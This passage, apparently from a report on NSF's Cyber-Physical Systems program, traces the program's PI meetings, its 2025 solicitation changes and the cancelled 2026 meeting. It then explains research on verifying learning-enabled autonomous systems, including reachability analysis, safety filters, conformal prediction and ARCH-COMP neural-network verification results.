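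Even a session led by researchers could reflect an agency's priorities. The Department of Agriculture's research-funding agency was a partner in the CPS program in 2018. Researchers from Iowa State and Kansas State organized that year's agriculture workshop, and Thomson, from the agency, gave the opening talk. In 2025 Thomson gave a keynote and helped run the agriculture workshop. Both the researchers and the agency, which had money for the subject, were interested in it, but the meeting programs do not show which influenced the other.

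A workshop held in April 2021 is better documented. CPS-VO's *Next Big Research Challenges in Cyber-Physical Systems Workshop* (2021) invited experts and program directors from NSF and other agencies to discuss what the field had solved, which problems it should work on next, and which mistakes it should stop making. NSF planned to share the resulting report with researchers and present it at the PI meeting, and Duke University (2021) noted that the organizers reported their findings there in June. An invited group that included agency officials had therefore discussed the priorities before the larger community heard about them.

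NSF also used the meetings to influence future proposals. The day before the 2024 meeting, 50 researchers who hoped to win their first CPS grants attended a workshop on what NSF and its reviewers expected. Each brought a poster on research they might propose.

On this evidence, the meetings did more to spread and refine a research agenda than to create one. But NSF funds projects that researchers propose, so two PIs who met at a poster and later wrote a proposal together would have changed what the field studied without changing a solicitation, and this evidence would not show it. Detecting that kind of influence would require comparing later proposals with records of who met whom, and attendance lists alone are not enough.

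### A wider solicitation and no meeting in 2026

The program that the meetings served is now part of Future Computing Research (NSF 25-543), which covers much of NSF's computing directorate. The solicitation replaced three others, including those for cyber-physical systems and for Smart and Connected Communities (NSF 2025). One track supports foundational research on cyber-physical systems, and the other supports research that starts from the needs of a particular community, such as a town or a group of infrastructure operators.

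The new terms favor smaller projects. NSF slides from August 2025 by Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, limit projects to $1 million over up to four years, a fifth of the limit for a Large project in the first competition. Researchers may now submit at most two proposals in any twelve months across all of the directorate's core programs. By 2025 the CPS program had made 1,424 awards worth about $856 million.

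The slides for applicants also stated that "No requirements from previous CPS and S&CC solicitations will be enforced." Attendance at PI meetings was probably one of those requirements, but the slides do not mention the meetings, and NSF could still require attendance as a condition of each award. Researchers with older grants may also remain bound by the terms they accepted.

In *Important 2026 CPS PI Meeting Information!*, King (2026) announced that NSF would hold no PI meeting that year and would instead host a series of smaller events on "CPS Directions", starting in the fall. King, who manages the meetings at Vanderbilt, gave no reason. Cost may have been a factor, since it was part of the reason the meeting had moved to Nashville. The change also fits the new solicitation, under which NSF welcomed proposals for workshops on emerging research directions, according to CPS-VO's *Solicitation/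 Call For Funding Proposals* (2025).

NSF's program directors requested a 20th-anniversary workshop for October 21 and 22, 2026, at George Mason University in Arlington. CPS-VO's *About the 20th NSF CPS Program Anniversary Workshop* named Chris Gill, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, as program chair. Participants were to assess two decades of research, identify the remaining problems and develop an agenda for the next twenty years. The anniversary fits the date of the 2006 workshop in Austin better than the date the grant program started.

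On December 1, 2026, almost six weeks after the scheduled dates, CPS-VO's page still described the workshop as a future event. The page had photographs of the meeting room and a contact for travel reimbursement, but no program, speaker list or report.

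## Learning-enabled autonomy at the meetings and on the portal

NSF's first CPS solicitation did not mention machine learning. In April 2021, NSF held a workshop on the field's next challenges, and the opening session was called "CPS in the Age of AI". By then, researchers had begun to use learning-enabled components to recognize objects, predict how other vehicles would move, and steer. How to show that such a system is safe came up several times at the PI meetings that followed.

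### Why learned components are hard to verify

To prove that a car with automatic braking is safe, an engineer normally starts from a model, which consists of equations for how the car moves and a program that controls when it brakes. Reachability analysis then computes a set containing every state the car could get into, where a state might be a combination of speed and distance to an obstacle. If no state in the set is a collision and the model is right, the car is safe.

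This method is hard to apply when a neural network recognizes the obstacles, because the engineer has no short specification of a pedestrian to check the network against. The network was also trained on a finite set of images, and the images it processes on the road will differ from them. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists this difference among the causes of fragility in learned components, along with the difficulty of the training problem and a lack of robustness.

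Feedback makes the analysis even harder, because the network's output affects how the car moves, which changes what the camera sees next. An analysis that allows for some error at each step has to carry that error forward, and after enough steps the set of possible states may be too large to prove anything.

### From the 2021 workshop to Pappas's keynote

The five speakers in the 2021 session were Morley Mao and Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan, Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois, Meeko Oishi of the University of New Mexico, and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. CPS-VO's agenda gives no titles or abstracts for their talks. Three later spoke on related subjects at PI meetings, Pappas and Ozay in 2022 keynotes and Oishi in a 2025 talk on alignment.

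The June 2021 PI meeting included a two-hour mini-workshop on "Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Engineering", according to CPS-VO's *2021 CPS Principal Investigators' Meeting Program Agenda*. Raj Rajkumar, who had chaired the 2006 workshop in Austin, gave a keynote on self-driving cars. In his slides, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), he asked whether such cars were a grand challenge for CPS or for AI.

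Pappas took up the same subject in November 2022 in *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in the Feedback Loop*. According to the abstract, deep learning had become one of the main ways for robots to sense their surroundings, and its success in games suggested that it would soon take over planning and control as well. But its brittleness had been exposed by crashes of driverless cars and by adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to make a network misread it. Pappas wanted CPS researchers to treat this as an opportunity, and proposed to keep the learned perception while working out how wrong it could be.

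The first part of the approach used robust control, a branch of control theory that deals with components engineers cannot model exactly. Engineers describe such a component by conditions that its inputs and outputs must always satisfy. Pappas named one tool of this kind, quadratic constraints, in the abstract of a later talk, *Conference Plenary Lecture*. A common type of artificial neuron takes a number x and outputs a number y, where y is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y(y − x) = 0 capture this behavior. If x is 3, only y = 3 satisfies all three, and if x is −2, only y = 0 does.

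A computer can then look for a weighted combination of these conditions, across all the neurons, that rules out unsafe outputs for a whole range of inputs. If it finds one, the network is safe over that range. If it finds none, the network may still be safe, because the search can miss a proof that exists. The range might be every image made by slightly changing the pixels of one photograph, which covers many adversarial attacks. Such a proof doesn't cover a street that looks unlike any photograph the engineers chose.

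The second part dealt with unfamiliar surroundings. A robot would build a semantic map of what objects are, where they are, and how uncertain each label is, and its planner would take that uncertainty into account. Pappas was also working with Nikolai Matni and Kostas Daniilidis on a CPS project that treated uncertainty as the interface between perception and control. On their slide, *Robust Learning for Perception Based Autonomous Systems*, they asked of machine learning methods, "are they suitable for safety-critical control loops?"

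The later plenary also covered safety filters, which check a learned controller's commands before the machine carries them out. Some filters use a control barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero while the system is safe. For the braking car, it could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 30 m/s with 80 meters of clear road, the margin is 80 − 56 = 24 meters. The filter lets the network's commands through while margin remains, and brakes when a command would use it up. But if a network also estimated the 80 meters, the filter is only as reliable as that estimate.

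Pappas had used a nearly identical title and abstract for a 2020 conference keynote, *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in Feedback Loop*. The ideas therefore predate NSF's 2021 workshop, and the PI meeting brought them to a wider group of funded researchers.

### Certification and trust in 2022

A mini-workshop on the day of Pappas's keynote covered design, verification and certification. Pierluigi Nuzzo of the University of Southern California, Luca Carlone of MIT and Peng Wei of George Washington University organized it. In their slides, CPS-VO's *Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), they asked how to speed up the use of AI in mission-critical systems without harming their safety records, and which advances would speed up certification.

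The talks covered work done both before and after a system goes into use. Samuel Coogan of Georgia Tech spoke about fast reachability analysis, which engineers can do at the design stage. Sriram Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado spoke about predictive runtime assurance, in which software on the machine predicts problems while the machine is operating. Hazem Torfah of Berkeley discussed how to learn operational design domains, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, in a form that a machine can monitor.

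These approaches can support one another. In a combination that the University of Pennsylvania's PRECISE Center described for autonomous vehicles, design-time analysis guarantees safety under stated assumptions, and run-time monitors help ensure that the assumptions hold. For example, if the analysis assumed clear weather, a monitor that detected fog would signal that the guarantee no longer applied, but the car would still need a safe way to slow down or stop.

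Francesco Borrelli of Berkeley named a drawback of safety guarantees in the title of his talk, "Safe CPS: Complexity, Guarantees and Conservatism". A car that brakes for every shadow may never hit a pedestrian, but it would be too cautious for most people to want to ride in.

Bruno Sinopoli of Washington University in St. Louis organized a related mini-workshop on trustworthy AI. Its description on CPS-VO distinguished social trust, or how people relate to autonomous systems, from technical trustworthiness, which covers safety, security and reliability. Control engineers understood the technical side well for traditional systems, but it remained largely an open problem for systems with modern AI in the control loop.

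### AI and alignment in 2025

The 2025 meeting reused the title "CPS in the Age of AI" for a panel, which Cathy Wu of MIT moderated. Wu, Lillian Ratliff of the University of Washington, and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh of the University of Southern California then ran a mini-workshop on open problems. According to the workshop description on CPS-VO, AI had progressed rapidly in digital systems but was "nascent" in cyber-physical ones. Unsolved problems included modeling, system design, closing the loop between sensing and action, and coordinating several machines. Each speaker was to present an open problem, and participants would then split up to work on possible solutions. The organizers hoped this would produce research teams and new proposals.

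At the same time, Salma Elmalaki of the University of California, Irvine, held a mini-workshop on human-AI alignment, which broadly means making AI systems act in accordance with what people want and value. Elmalaki organized it around three gaps:

- Researchers lacked rigorous ways to define and measure trustworthiness, transparency, explainability, fairness and sustainability.
- Existing sociotechnical methods, which consider people and technology together, had shortcomings that researchers needed to identify.
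- Researchers needed to assess how advances in human-AI collaboration would affect large systems and society.

Two talks addressed the first gap. Oishi spoke about formalizing human-centered principles, and Bolei Zhou of UCLA spoke about learning from a person's interventions in automated driving. Two more talks addressed the third gap, one on involving communities in design and the other on economics-inspired machine learning. The second gap had a panel instead of talks, with draft questions about how social science could inform alignment and what to tell policymakers about the limits of models.

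The schedule allowed about six minutes for each talk and twenty minutes for parallel discussions at three tables. Participants could compare research problems in that time, but they could hardly define fairness for a traffic network. Participants used "alignment" more broadly than a verification researcher would use "safety". For example, a controller might provably avoid every collision and still give some neighborhoods much longer waits at traffic lights.

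### Conformal prediction with 99 test runs

On the second day, Deshmukh and Lars Lindemann, then also at the University of Southern California, taught an hour-long tutorial on conformal prediction. This method bounds a learned component's error without requiring a model of how the component works. The tutorial had the same title as their survey with Pappas and two other researchers.

Suppose a network in the braking car estimates the distance to an obstacle. Engineers make 99 test approaches, called calibration runs, and keep their data out of the network's training. On each run, they use accurate measuring equipment to find the network's largest error, and they then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They also choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 5%.

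The bound is the k-th smallest error. With n calibration runs and an allowed failure rate d, k is (n + 1)(1 − d), rounded up to a whole number. Here n = 99 and d = 0.05, so k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2 meters, the network's error on the next approach will be at most 2 meters with at least 95% probability. The safety filter can subtract those 2 meters from its margin, leaving 22 of the 24 meters in the earlier example.

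The guarantee depends on the runs being exchangeable, which means every ordering of the 99 old runs and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, and the calculation takes little more than sorting a list.

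The 95% is an average over the new run and the calibration runs, so an unlucky set of calibration runs can give a bound that is too small. With 99 independent runs, about one set in twenty gives a bound that holds less than 91% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues note that conformal prediction can also provide guarantees for the particular calibration set used.

Guaranteeing a lower failure rate takes more runs. At a 5% failure rate, k is larger than n when there are fewer than 19 runs, so the method gives no finite bound. At a failure rate of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 runs. The method is therefore practical for bounding ordinary errors, but much less practical for showing that a car almost never makes a serious one.

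The guarantee also weakens when deployment differs from calibration. If the engineers tested the car on dry roads in daylight and a customer drives it in snow, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and it may well be larger than all 99 old ones. The engineers can cause a similar problem if they use the bound to change how the car brakes, because the car will then approach obstacles differently than it did in the tests. They can widen the bound to allow for some change, but they have to assume a limit on how large the change could be.

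The CPS-VO agenda listed a tutorial on decision-making in changing environments in another room at the same hour, so PIs had to choose between learning about the guarantee and learning about conditions that can undermine it.

### Learning and safety in project titles

Poster titles give a rough idea of how many funded projects dealt with these subjects. The table compares CPS-VO's project lists for 2024 and 2025, leaving out demonstrations. A title counts under learning if it contains "learning", "AI", "artificial intelligence", "neural", "ANN" (artificial neural network) or "LLM" (large language model). It counts under safety if it contains a word beginning with "safe", "verif" or "assur".

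| Poster titles | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All listed posters | 172 | 133 |
| Learning or AI | 48 (28%) | 35 (26%) |
| Safety, verification or assurance | 28 (16%) | 20 (15%) |
| Both | 11 (6%) | 10 (8%) |

In both 2024 and 2025, about a quarter of the poster titles mentioned learning, but most of those did not mention safety. The shares barely changed, which is unsurprising because NSF grants last several years. Eight of the ten 2025 titles that mentioned both subjects had also been on the 2024 list.

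The counts miss some relevant work, such as Paulo Tabuada's UCLA project on "Formally Correct Deep Perception". They also include some work that has little to do with autonomy, such as a 2024 poster on "verifiable authenticity" in industrial networks. Some projects had more than one poster. One on neural networks for mission-critical systems appeared three times in 2024 and once in 2025.

One 2025 poster, on testing, debugging and repairing autonomous vehicles in near-collisions, came from a separate NSF program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Bo Han of George Mason University was the project's lead PI. The poster's title uses only the program's initials, SLES, so neither count includes it. No title on the 2024 list has that label. Mario Sznaier's similarly named "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems" was a CPS grant. It was the subject of a short talk (Sznaier 2021) and of posters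 at the next three meetings.

Only one title on either list mentioned alignment, and it named no physical system. It belonged to a 2025 poster from Mengdi Wang's project at Princeton on decoding, the step in which a language model chooses its next words.

### The DARPA tools portal

The defense research agency DARPA ran a program called Assured Autonomy to develop tools for checking learning-enabled systems throughout their use. Its test problems involved autonomous vehicles of military interest, but DARPA expected the tools to be useful elsewhere and wanted them to be public. NSF-funded infrastructure supported the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the program's results. At NSF's June 2020 review of the CPS-VO, Yogesh Barve of Vanderbilt reported on setting up the portal.

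The site lists about two dozen tools. Engineers can use them to generate test scenarios, verify neural networks, estimate how much confidence to place in a network's output, or help a system recover from a failure. The ALC Design Studio is an integrated tool for designing systems with learning-enabled components. Another tool helps engineers write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The tools cover much of what the 2022 certification workshop had asked for, although the list does not show whether any regulator accepted their results.

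### Neural-network controllers in the ARCH competition

CPS-VO also hosts a group for ARCH, an international workshop on verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Before the first workshop in 2014, the organizers announced that they would publish accepted benchmarks on CPS-VO, where version control and comments would let researchers maintain them over time. The workshop later added a "friendly competition", in which developers run their tools on shared problems without being ranked.

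CPS-VO's *Program ARCH 2026 (June 03)*, which also includes the programs from earlier years, first lists an AI competition category in 2019. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt has led it every year since. Participants choose the benchmarks in the group's forum on CPS-VO, which anyone can join. The 2026 benchmark files and results are on other sites, so the portal's main contribution to the current competition is the forum.

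In the 2026 competition, developers applied four tools, including immrax, which Coogan helped develop, to twelve benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). One benchmark is similar to the braking car. A car traveling at about 30 m/s is 79 to 100 meters behind another when the car in front suddenly slows down. A small neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car's acceleration. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 meters plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, or 52 meters at 30 m/s.

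CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved in about three seconds that the controller meets this requirement from every permitted starting state. Ordinary simulation could have tested only some of them. Several benchmarks have more than one version, making 23 versions in all. CORA proved 14 safe or successful, found violations in seven, and was inconclusive on two. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covered a smaller range of starting states than the benchmark specified.

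Five of the violations came from a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. When the pilot always chose the worst acceleration the advice allowed, CORA could prove only one of four starting conditions safe. One of the undecided cases was a spacecraft docking with another. Simulations looked stable, but the set of possible states grew so quickly that CORA could prove nothing.

Engineers can make a controller much easier to verify by changing how they train it. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, the verification tool CORA took about 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training. It took about two seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

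Neural-network verification is NP-complete, and Sasaki and colleagues say current methods cannot yet handle the very large networks in many real applications. All twelve benchmarks also leave out perception, because they give the controller quantities such as speed and position directly. A car that has to estimate distance from a camera image could still get it wrong, even with a verified controller.
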